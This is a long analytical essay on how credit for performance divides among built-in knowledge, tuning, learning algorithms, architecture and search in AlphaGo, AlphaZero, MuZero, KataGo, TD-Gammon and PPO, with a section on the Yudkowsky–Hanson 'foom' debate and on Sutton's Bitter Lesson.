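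AlphaZero is a better test because it used the same structure for three games. Chess doesn't suit a convolutional network especially well, because its rules vary with position (pawns can advance two squares only from their starting rank) and a queen can cross the whole board in one move, as Silver and colleagues point out. If tree search and convolution were really just knowledge of Go, they should have been of little use in chess. Marcus complained that each version's built-in features restrict it to one game, which is true of the inputs and the rules but not of the search or the network design. He accepts that the same machinery may well be enough for other two-player games without chance or hidden information.

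He also predicted that a system able to handle both Atari and board games would likely need more built-in machinery than a program for either alone. MuZero handled both less than two years later, and it gives his view mixed support. He had stressed that AlphaZero depended entirely on people to supply the rules. MuZero's search did not need them, so $k$ in his notation shrank. But MuZero kept tree search and convolution, and Schrittwieser and colleagues had to add machinery for the model and the rewards, so $a$ did not shrink.

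Marcus also questions whether less built-in structure is a good goal in itself. A baby ibex on a cliff is better off with some built-in ability to climb than with a long period of trial and error, and a robot could leave the factory already able to walk. Marcus proposed ten things to build into AI systems, such as representations of objects and of causality. In a 2017 debate with him, Yann LeCun, who did much of the early work on convolutional networks, thought that none of them needed to be innate. Marcus replied by citing LeCun's own 1989 paper on convolution, which argued that networks generalise better when designers build in more knowledge of the task. He concedes that his positive case is the weaker half of his argument, since nobody has systematically searched for the built-in knowledge that helps across many kinds of problem.

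### Tuning as a hidden source of strength

Designers also choose some of a system's settings before training or play. These settings, called hyperparameters, include the constant that scales exploration in the search. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind tuned AlphaGo's settings for playing games.

The designers first tried changing one setting at a time, playing 1,000 games per value. Testing one value took 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so testing six settings with five values each would have taken more than eight days. They switched to *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the combination of settings with the largest expected improvement. Because the model accounts for chance in the results, 50 games per combination were enough.

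| What they tuned | Result against the version with the old settings |
|---|---|
| Search settings, in two versions before the Lee Sedol match | 63.2% and 64.4% of games won (94 and 103 Elo) |
| How to divide thinking time among the moves | 66.5% of games won (about 119 Elo) |
| Fast players that generated training games, in four versions | 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo |

They also give 66.5% as the gain from tuning the version that DeepMind entered in the match. All these figures come from games between versions of AlphaGo, so the gains against other opponents may have been smaller. But changing the search settings and the thinking time didn't alter the network's weights, and each change was worth around 100 Elo. The gains also built up, because each team passed its settings on to the next version.

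Better settings also led to better training data, because DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks on games by the fast players, which took about a quarter of a second per move. Putting the old settings back into the finished program would therefore measure tuning's effect on its play but miss the effect on its training.

AlphaGo's settings also interacted, and Chen and colleagues found combinations that nobody could have reached by tuning one setting at a time, or in some cases even two. The best settings changed again when DeepMind moved AlphaGo to faster chips.

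Tuning even changed AlphaGo's design. Early versions judged a position by combining the network's estimate of its value with the results of fast random games played to the end, and one setting controlled the weight given to each. As AlphaGo improved, the optimiser gave the network's estimate increasing weight, until the team dropped the random games.

People still had to guide the process. When Chen and colleagues tried to vary the mixture over the course of a game, two numbers in their formula depended on each other so strongly that hand-tuning failed. They noticed that the good formulas all gave nearly the same mixture at move 150, so they rewrote the formula around that move. This made sense to them because AlphaGo's games against itself usually reached their turning point between moves 150 and 200.

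Silver and colleagues tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings on a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again for the 40-day run on the network from the three-day run. They did not intervene during each training run. They don't report how many Elo points the tuning added.

An ablation table doesn't show how much a team gained by choosing among designs, because rejected designs are not part of the finished system. Suppose a team tests 20 network designs whose strengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 Elo. The best of the 20 will on average be about 93 Elo stronger than the typical one, but readers can't see that gain unless the team also publishes the other 19. Marcus compares this to the "file drawer" problem in psychology and medicine, where failed studies go unpublished, and he suggests that machine learning researchers also register their experiments in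 advance.

Some of this may not count as human knowledge. People decided what to tune and wrote the formulas, but an optimiser chose the settings, and testing them took a great deal of computation. Someone who credits AlphaGo mainly to computation could fairly attribute some of these Elo points to it as well.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on simple methods

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), also published by the AI safety institute MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence in an older argument with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought an AI system could improve so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world, which they called "foom", while Hanson thought this unlikely.

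As Yudkowsky recalls it, Hanson had doubted that a system's overall design, or "architecture", matters much compared with accumulated knowledge of each domain and specialised parts from many companies. If that were right, a single lab with a simple program shouldn't have been able to get far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and became stronger. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without improving their own design. Yudkowsky grants that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI, but he thinks progress would not have looked like this if capability had to come from slow accumulation.

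Hanson replied that computer science has always produced simple general tools that are superhuman at narrow tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another, but saw no reason to think it was the last one needed. He expects that doing most of the work in an economy will require complicated combinations of many tools, in which the details matter much more than the overall design. He therefore considers one more tool little evidence either way. In *How Different AGI Software*, another post on the dispute, he adds that most of the value of innovation comes in many small lumps, usually from detailed practice.

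The best answer to Hanson is that AlphaGo Zero simplified an existing system rather than just adding another tool. Its predecessor was a complicated combination of parts, and the simpler design beat it. Hanson's argument holds only if this kind of simplification stops working somewhere between Go and broader tasks, and results from one game aren't enough to tell whether it does.

Yudkowsky's case also has a gap, because DeepMind threw out knowledge of how to play Go but kept a lot of knowledge of how to build Go programs. Researchers had first introduced Monte Carlo tree search for Go, the network design came from image recognition, and the search settings from earlier runs. Much of this knowledge had accumulated across many groups, as Hanson would expect, even though the resulting program was simple.

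Daniel Kokotajlo later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a standard network with a lot of compute beat many specialised systems. Their success is harder to reconcile with Hanson's view than AlphaGo Zero's, because language covers so many tasks. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, these models relied on human knowledge, since they learned from text that people wrote.

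### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the general case for simple methods. Looking back on 70 years of AI research, he observes that researchers often try to build knowledge into their programs, which always helps in the short term but in the long run stops helping and even gets in the way. He says breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning. He thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually overtakes one that can't.

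Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, speech systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost a competition to statistical systems that did much more calculation. The self-play programs also partly fit the pattern. Sutton lists symmetries among the things designers should not build in, and AlphaZero did not use them. KataGo learned faster partly because it had inputs specific to Go, which fits his claim that built-in knowledge helps in the short term.

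The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied a week later with six objections. Three of them make the same basic point, that people haven't taken human ingenuity out of these systems but have moved it somewhere else:

- People designed convolution to handle objects that can appear anywhere in an image. A network that had to learn this for itself would need vastly more computation.
- If a network mistakes a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, collecting and labelling more images is still a way of putting in human knowledge. People could have built in the fact that colours look different under different light.
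- Most problems still need a person to design a suitable network and training procedure.

Brooks's other three points are about the resources that learning methods use. Networks need far more examples than people do, and only large companies can pay for the biggest training runs. Chips are improving more slowly, and a self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. Special-purpose chips save power, but engineers have to design them around particular networks. Brooks concludes that a fair comparison should count everything each method requires, including human effort.

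Sutton already concedes part of the first objection when he says that modern vision systems use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. He wants designers to build in only methods for discovering things, and his best answer to the rest is probably that such methods can be reused across many tasks. DeepMind carried AlphaZero's search and most of its settings from Go to chess and shogi, whereas Stockfish's rules about king safety are useless in Go. People still have to do the design work, as Brooks would insist, but the same work serves more tasks.

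Brooks's point about chips affects Sutton's explanation more than his account of the history. Sutton expected general methods to win because computation gets cheaper. Companies can keep scaling for a while by spending more, but if computation stopped getting cheaper, built-in knowledge could stay worthwhile for much longer.

### The dispute since 2025

It is unclear whether language models support Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" or contradict it. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people cite the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton wasn't sure that the models qualify, because they use enormous amounts of computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from their training text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another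 example of the losing approach in his essay. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), The Tech's report on a lecture he gave at MIT, describes them as both an example and a counterexample to the essay. Sutton said in the lecture that we have to wait and see whether an opposing approach will eventually replace them.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with Sutton in 2025. The paper proposes moving from human data to systems that learn through their own interactions, according to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). In The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, Sutton complains that designers now build knowledge into models at design time.

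Patel's main objection was that the two approaches can be combined by training a model on human text first and then letting it learn from experience. He noted that models built this way had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to ordinary planning than to learning about the physical world. He agreed that people could in principle start with human knowledge, but said that in practice this had always turned out badly because researchers get locked into it, an explanation he admitted was speculative. AlphaGo partly contradicts him, since it started from human games and still beat Lee Sedol, although AlphaGo Zero later overtook it.

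Other critics accept Sutton's direction but doubt that scale is enough. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* argues that scaling leaves models unpredictable, so users encounter errors where they most need help. Sutton doesn't recommend relying on scale alone either. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he and Javed, his co-founder, have also called synthetic data "a big mistake".

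At MIT, Sutton said he wants an agent with nothing specific to the world built in and a core design that might fit into about five pages of code. He acknowledged that he can't yet show it working at a large scale, because there is still no reliable continual learning, in which a network keeps learning without losing what it knew.

Sutton also gives people more credit for today's systems than the essay might suggest. When Patel asked where good generalisation comes from, meaning a network's ability to apply what it learned in one situation to another, Sutton credited the researchers. In his view, the standard procedure for adjusting weights will solve the problems a network trains on, but nothing in it favours solutions that generalise well, so people try different designs until they find one that does. Marcus and Brooks had said much the same about hidden human work. Unlike them, Sutton wants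 algorithms to take over that work. He also told Patel that the Bitter Lesson is only an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

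## The learning algorithm and the network architecture

Long before AlphaGo Zero, researchers argued over how much credit TD-Gammon's learning algorithm deserved. Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote the program in the early 1990s, and it learned backgammon by playing against itself.

### TD-Gammon and the hill-climber

As Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, the program's network takes a position and estimates how the game will end. To choose a move, the program scores every position it could reach with its dice roll and picks the best one. It trains by *temporal-difference learning*, or TD, which moves each estimate towards the estimate that follows it. After every move, the weights $w$ change by

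$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at move $t$, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the estimate for position $k$ fastest. Suppose White's estimated chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.6 after a move. The increase of 0.1 suggests that the earlier estimates were too low, so the rule adjusts the weights to raise them slightly. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly this correction fades for positions further back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$.

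Tesauro first gave the network only the number of checkers at each place on the board. After 200,000 games, a version with 40 hidden units (the nodes between input and output) played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used handcrafted features. He then added Neurogammon's features to the TD network, and later versions also had more training and a short search. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

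Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested whether TD was really the reason, an argument they had begun in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996). They took a network much like one of Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, and replaced TD with *hill-climbing*:

1. Start with a champion whose weights are all zero.
2. Make a challenger by adding a little random noise to the champion's weights.
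3. Let the two play two pairs of games. Both games in a pair use the same dice rolls, with the order of play reversed.
4. If the challenger wins at least three of the four, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Then repeat from step 2.

This procedure never identifies which positions or weights led to a win. The 5% step limits the damage when a bad challenger wins by luck, and Pollack and Blair raised the winning threshold to five games out of six and later seven out of eight. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program, and their best players won about 45%. They believed this was about the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks without handcrafted features. They concluded that TD had helped but wasn't essential, and that self-play and the nature of backgammon mattered more.

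They tested the self-play part of this claim directly by having the champion and the challenger each play a fixed third network instead of each other. Learning against a weak opponent was fast at first and then slowed. Learning against a strong one started very slowly because almost every game was a loss. Using the champion itself as the opponent worked better than any of these, presumably because an equal opponent keeps the chance of winning near a half, where results are most informative.

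Their evidence about backgammon is less direct. They took positions from the hill-climber's games and played each one out 200 times. As long as the two sides' checkers could still hit each other, the chance of winning mostly stayed between 15% and 85%, so an early mistake seldom made the rest of a game useless for learning. Backgammon also has no draws, so two copies of a player can't settle into drawing with each other, as they might in chess. Tesauro had already pointed out that the dice push self-play into varied positions, and that even an evaluation that just adds up fixed values plays better than a typical beginner.

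In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), Tesauro replied that the two methods had not reached the same level. He ran his 1992 networks against Pubeval under Pollack and Blair's conditions:

| Player | Games won against Pubeval |
|---|---|
| Hill-climbing, 20 hidden units | 40–45% |
| TD, 10 hidden units | 50.7% |
| TD, 20 hidden units | 55.7% |
| TD, 40 hidden units | 60.2% |

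A gap of eleven to sixteen percentage points is large in backgammon, because luck lets weak players win often. Tesauro put it at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale that backgammon players use, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

He suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a linear evaluation, in which each feature of the position has the same value whatever else is on the board. Pubeval is built from linear evaluations, and hill-climbing couldn't match it. When he repeated the experiment, his best player won 41% of its games, and its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. A network with weights that small behaves almost like a linear one. He offered this explanation as a working hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't settle whether it is correct.

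I think the results support a narrower claim than Pollack and Blair's. Self-play with hill-climbing, a very crude learning rule, can take a backgammon network from winning no games against Pubeval to winning 40% of them. TD adds a large further improvement that hill-climbing didn't find. Which one counts as the main cause depends on whether the goal is decent play or strong play. The comparison doesn't cover the later TD-Gammon, with its features and search.

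Hill-climbing also needed some care. When Pollack and Blair repeated their first run ten times with the same schedule for raising the winning threshold, only one of the ten players was any good. All ten were competitive once the researchers tied the threshold to how often challengers succeeded. Still, their advice to test any successful setup with the weakest possible learning algorithm seems right to me, since otherwise nobody would know how much self-play could do by itself.

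### Four networks trained on the same games

Pollack and Blair changed the learning rule and kept the network nearly the same. Silver and colleagues did the reverse for AlphaGo Zero. Its single network replaced AlphaGo Lee's separate policy and value networks, and it used *residual blocks* instead of plain convolutional layers. In a residual block, a shortcut adds the block's input to its output, so the layers inside only have to learn a correction to the input, which makes deep networks easier to train.

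Silver and colleagues built all four combinations of separate or combined policy and value networks with plain or residual blocks. They trained each on the same fixed set of games from AlphaGo Zero's self-play, with the same loss, and then had them play each other using AlphaGo Zero's search with five seconds a move. Residual blocks added over 600 Elo, and combining the two networks added about another 600. A lead of 600 Elo gives the stronger player odds of about 32 to 1 of winning a game.

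The combined network was slightly worse at predicting professional players' moves but better at predicting who would win. Silver and colleagues think it played better mainly because the two tasks share one internal representation, which has to be useful for both. They also mention that it takes less computation to run. A program that runs two networks on every position completes fewer simulations in five seconds, so some of the 600 Elo may come from extra search. A match with equal simulations instead of equal time would show how much.

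Using a fixed set of games rules out one explanation for the better network's win, that it had generated better games to learn from. In an actual training run, however, the network generates its own games. A better network would guide a better search, which would produce better targets for the next network, so the gap could grow. It could also shrink if the weaker design caught up after more training. The experiment doesn't show which would happen. The games also came from a program with a combined residual network, so they may have suited that design.

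Silver and colleagues introduce this experiment as a way to separate architecture from algorithm, but it only varies the architecture. All four networks learned from games that the new algorithm had produced. The algorithm's share can't be calculated by subtracting 1,200 points for the architecture from the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, which would leave about 250. The 5,185 is the rating of a larger network trained for 40 days, and even the oldest design in the experiment had better training data than AlphaGo Lee ever had. To measure the algorithm's effect, Silver and colleagues would also have needed to train the new architecture with the old procedure.

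### ELF OpenGo, a replication

Complete self-play runs are expensive, and for a while few groups outside DeepMind could afford one. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at Facebook rebuilt AlphaZero for Go. The main run used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and reached a superhuman level in nine days. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals.

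The method therefore works without DeepMind's own code, but Tian and colleagues had to choose several settings that were missing from the published papers. One was the search's exploration constant, $c_{\text{puct}}$. They tried 0.5, 1.5 and 5 in shortened training runs, and 1.5 was clearly the best.

Tian and colleagues also compared the training procedures of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero by training a small network with each for 12 hours. The network trained with AlphaZero's procedure beat the other 100 games to 0. They attribute this to the time AlphaZero saves by not testing each new network before using it. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by the same score. So a score like that can come from a mundane difference in how the work is scheduled, at least early in training.

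ELF OpenGo never fully mastered *ladders*, sequences of forced captures that can run across the board and that human beginners learn early. Whether a ladder works often depends on stones far from where it starts, but a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring points. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks have the wrong *inductive bias* (a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others before it sees any data) for ladders. They think the network memorised particular ladders instead of learning the general pattern. Quadrupling the search simulations reduced the mistakes but didn't eliminate them.

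### KataGo's fifty-fold saving

KataGo needed 1.4 GPU-years to surpass ELF OpenGo, which had taken 74. To find out why, Wu did shorter training runs of about two days, each with one of KataGo's techniques removed. Unlike the four AlphaGo Zero networks, each run generated its own games, so the results include any effect that removing the technique had on the training data.

| Technique removed | Kind | Elo at about two days | Slowdown |
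|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Playout cap randomisation | General | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | General | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | General | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Auxiliary policy target | General | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Ownership and score targets | Go-specific | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and optimisations | Go-specific | 1,168 | 1.55 |

The slowdown is how many times as much computation the run needed to reach its rating as the full system needed to reach the same one. The techniques work as follows:

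- **Playout cap randomisation.** KataGo searches thoroughly on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and the policy trains only on the thorough searches. The quick turns let it finish more games, which gives the value output more results to learn from.
- **Forced playouts and policy target pruning.** The search must give every move it tries at the root a minimum number of visits, so that a good but unlikely move gets a fair chance. KataGo then removes the extra visits to bad moves from the training target, so the policy doesn't learn to imitate them.
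- **Global pooling.** Some layers calculate averages and maximums over the whole board and pass them to every point. This lets the network take distant stones into account.
- **Auxiliary policy target.** The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move. KataGo never uses this prediction in play, but learning it improves the network.
- **Ownership and score targets.** The network predicts who will own each point at the end, and by how much the winner will win. If it has misjudged one corner, the error points to that corner, whereas a bare loss could have come from anywhere on the board.
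- **Go-specific inputs and optimisations.** The input marks ladders, the number of free points next to each group, and areas that are certain to survive. Two small rules about passing also shorten the end of the game.

If the slowdowns multiply, the general techniques together are worth

$$1.37 \times 1.25 \times 1.60 \times 1.30 \approx 3.6,$$

and the Go-specific ones $1.65 \times 1.55 \approx 2.6$. All six come to about 9.1. The total saving was about 50, which leaves a factor of $50 / 9.1 \approx 5.5$ that the ablations don't explain.

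Wu gives two reasons for the gap. Several techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended, so 9.1 is probably too low for the full 19 days. The rest of the gap is probably due to differences in infrastructure and implementation, which Wu couldn't check without thousands of GPUs.

Some of KataGo's savings in compute may also come from things that Wu didn't ablate. KataGo began with a small network of 6 residual blocks and moved to larger ones in stages, ending at 20. Wu estimates that running the smallest network takes about a twenty-fourth as much compute as running the largest, so the early games used very little. KataGo also searched less than ELF OpenGo, averaging about 225 simulations a move at first and 400 later, compared with 1,600. The ablations tried fixed searches of between 100 and 600 simulations, so they don't show how much compute KataGo saved by not using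 1,600.

The multiplication is also only a rough guide, because it ignores interactions between techniques. The product is too low if two of them partly do the same job, and too high if they depend on each other.

The size of the unexplained factor also depends on which program KataGo is compared with. Wu estimates that KataGo was about 10 times as efficient as Leela Zero, a volunteer project that also replicated AlphaGo Zero's method. The factor of 9.1 would explain nearly all of that difference. The comparison favors Leela Zero, which ended with a network twice as deep and learned partly from games by ELF's networks. But Leela Zero also trained over years, compared with ELF OpenGo's two weeks, and Wu notes that longer training reduces the waste from running so many machines at once. This fits the idea that part of the factor of 5.5 came from training ELF OpenGo so quickly.

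The split between general and Go-specific techniques depends partly on how the ownership targets are classified. Only Go has ownership of points, but Wu sees a general principle behind these targets, which is that when a result is made up of smaller results, it helps to predict those as well. If the targets counted as general, the general techniques would improve efficiency by a factor of 5.9 and the Go-specific ones by a factor of 1.55. Either way, AlphaZero's plain method could have been much more efficient, and some of KataGo's gain came from knowledge of Go.

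### PPO, TRPO and misplaced credit

Wu set out to measure each of KataGo's techniques. With the reinforcement learning method PPO, people spent years crediting *clipping*, its way of limiting each training step, before anyone checked the rest of the code. For an action $a$ in a situation $s$, PPO looks at the ratio of its new probability to its old one and maximises

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

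where $A$ estimates how much better the action was than expected. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, making a good action more than 20% likelier brings no further benefit. The purpose is to keep the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates of $A$ come from the old policy and become unreliable further away. TRPO, the older method, has the same aim but limits the average change in the policy directly, which takes more computation.

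The factorial experiment by Engstrom and colleagues on the simulated humanoid showed that nine small additions in PPO's code mattered more to its lead than the PPO step itself. They also tested two other simulated bodies, and a version of PPO with no clipping:

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
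| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| Standard PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping, with the additions | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO leads standard TRPO by 501 points on Walker and 470 on Hopper. The Shapley shares of the additions are 408 and 397 points, over 80% of the lead in both cases, which supports the main finding. But with the additions in place, using the PPO step instead of the TRPO step raises the score by 242 points on Walker and lowers it by 224 on Humanoid, so I don't think Engstrom and colleagues are right that the choice of step has no significant effect.

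They also trained PPO with every combination of four of the additions. Getting the best results required rescaling the rewards, setting the initial weights in a particular way, and lowering the learning rate over time. None of these three additions is specific to PPO.

The ratio can exceed its limits despite clipping. At the start of each update the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. If that step is large enough to push the ratio past a limit, clipping removes the incentive to go further but doesn't pull the ratio back. In the experiments, the largest ratios regularly passed the limit, although the policy as a whole didn't change too much, and how far it moved depended partly on the additions.

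In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, removing clipping from PPO made little difference on Humanoid but lowered the score on Walker by 425 points, well outside the margin of error. They had searched for the best additions for the version without clipping but used the usual ones for standard PPO, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the version without clipping. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes PPO without clipping as indistinguishable from the full method.

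More recent work confirms that details of the code can matter a lot. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games with matching settings. Three of them beat a professional human tester in half of their trials, and the other two in fewer than 15%. Hundal and colleagues suspect that the weaker two contain serious bugs, which are a different problem from the deliberate additions in PPO's code.

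Even the three good implementations differed significantly in nine games. One cause was a default limit on how long a game could last. In Atlantis, the original implementation averaged about 2.1 million points and the other two around 0.9 million, but the original's average fell to 0.85 million when it used the same limit as the others. Using the same limit for all three removed the differences in three of the nine games. Two other discrepancies in the code did not matter. When an earlier study of a different algorithm, DDPG, was repeated with another implementation, two of its three conclusions no longer held.

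Ordinary settings can also decide which method performs better. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) compares PPO with a variant, BPPO, on a simple task of driving a car up a hill. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and large batches, BPPO scored 91.9 and PPO −22.0. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and smaller batches, BPPO scored −99.6 and PPO 92.6. Either method could look far better if a paper reported results from only one of these settings.

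*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes that the implementation is part of the algorithm. By that definition, PPO still beat TRPO on these three tasks. But the explanation for its success was wrong, which matters to anyone building on PPO because they need to know which parts to keep. *Directional-Clamp PPO* (2025) describes two attempts to improve PPO by changing the clipping, which was assumed to explain its success. The two attempts changed it in opposite ways, and which works better depends on the task and the settings.

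## What search contributes during training and during play

All four networks in the architecture experiment by Silver and colleagues played with AlphaGo Zero's search, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the search contributed. Search is hard to isolate because a program like AlphaGo Zero uses it for three purposes, and switching it off for one leaves the other two in place.

During training, search provides the policy's targets, which are probabilities based on its visit counts. The program also uses these counts to pick its self-play moves, so search affects which positions come up and who wins from them. After training, search picks the moves in a match.

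In AlphaGo Zero, one search of 1,600 simulations produced both the policy's training target and the move played, but a programmer could separate them. In the earlier example, the network preferred move A and the search preferred B. The program could store the search's probabilities as a target but play A. The policy would learn to favour B, while the games would continue from A. Or the program could play B and train the policy on something simpler than a full search. The value output would also learn differently in the two cases, because it learns from the results of the games.

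### Why search usually improves the policy

Silver and colleagues describe MCTS as a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes one way of playing and returns a better one. The idea rests on a standard result in reinforcement learning. Let $Q^p(s,a)$ be the average result of playing move $a$ in position $s$ and then following policy $p$, and let $V^p(s)$ be the average result of following $p$ from the start. If a new policy $\pi$ satisfies

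$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^p(s,a) \ge V^p(s)$$

in every position, then a player who always follows $\pi$ does at least as well as one who follows $p$ against the same opponent. It is therefore enough to shift probability towards moves that are better than the policy's average move, one position at a time.

In the example, suppose A is really worth −0.4, because the opponent will find the strong reply. Also suppose B is worth +0.4 and C is worth 0. The network's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an average result of −0.12. The search's probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0 after ten simulations give +0.24.

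A real search has only the network's estimates of these values and a limited number of simulations, so it has no such guarantee. If the search in the example had stopped after two simulations, both would have gone to A. The target would have been 1, 0 and 0, with an average result of −0.4, and training on it would have made the network worse.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this problem when they trained MuZero with small searches. They replaced the visit counts with

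$$\pi_a \propto p_a \exp\bigl(Q(s,a)/\tau\bigr),$$

where $\tau = 0.1$ and any move the search hasn't tried gets a $Q$ of zero. After two simulations in the example, A has an average value of −0.1, and the formula gives about 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. B comes out ahead even though the search hasn't looked at it yet, because what the search did find counts against A.

More simulations don't help if the values are wrong. Hamrick and colleagues took trained MuZero agents and replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy, tries every move at one depth before going deeper, and then picks the move with the highest value. Scores collapsed even when the search used the real game simulator instead of MuZero's learned model, so errors in the model can't be the whole explanation. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough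 to look at each one once. Yet picking the action with the highest value did much worse than following the raw policy.

Their explanation is that the network has little experience of positions that follow moves it rates poorly, so its value estimates are least reliable there. A search that picks the highest value it finds will often choose a move whose value is overestimated. MCTS is less prone to this error because the policy keeps most of its simulations on familiar moves.

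### AlphaGo Zero without its search

The simplest way to measure what search contributes during play is to remove it from a finished program. Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network in the same tournament as the full system. The raw network reached 3,055 Elo and the full system 5,185. Under the Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap implies odds of about 200,000 to 1, which are too extreme to verify by having the two play each other.

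AlphaGo Zero's raw network was still a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, had an Elo rating of 3,144 in that tournament, using a full search and 176 GPUs. The raw network used a single network evaluation per move and was rated 89 points lower, which gives it an expected score of about 0.37 against AlphaGo Fan.

Removing search from the finished AlphaGo Zero lowered its rating by 2,130 Elo points, but that figure understates how much search contributed. During training, search had also chosen the moves in the games the network learned from, and the network had learned to imitate the search results. To measure all three uses of search, DeepMind would have had to train another version without it. If that version had reached 2,000 Elo, for example, search would have contributed 3,185 points in total.

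The 2,130 points come from search and the trained network together. A search guided by random weights gets useful information only from lines that reach the end of the game, so the same simulations would presumably have added far less to an untrained network. The gap also depends on how well the raw network plays, and researchers have since trained chess transformers to play strongly without search.

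### Separating the three jobs in MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained the missing versions for MuZero. They used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero; Minipacman, a simplified Pacman with changing mazes; Sokoban; Go on a 9 × 9 board; and control of three simulated bodies, Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid. They trained each version ten times on each task and scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

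| Targets | Moves in training | Moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of lookahead | Raw network | Raw network | 46.7 |
| Full search | Raw network | Raw network | 68.5 |
| One step of lookahead | Full search | Raw network | 66.7 |
| Full search | Full search | Raw network | 90.3 |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100 |

The first four rows form a complete factorial design for search's two jobs in training. Search for targets alone adds 21.8 points, and search for data alone adds 20.0. Together they add 43.6, so the interaction is

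$$I = 90.3 - 68.5 - 66.7 + 46.7 = 1.8.$$

The Shapley shares are

$$\phi_{\text{targets}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(21.8 + 23.6) = 22.7, \qquad \phi_{\text{data}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(20.0 + 21.8) = 20.9.$$

Taken at face value, these figures mean that the two jobs matter about equally and hardly affect each other. But the scores are medians across very different tasks, and subtracting one median from another doesn't give the effect on a typical task. The scores for each task look much less tidy:

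| Task | Search for targets only | Search for data only | Both | Added by test-time search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
| 9 × 9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 44.5 |
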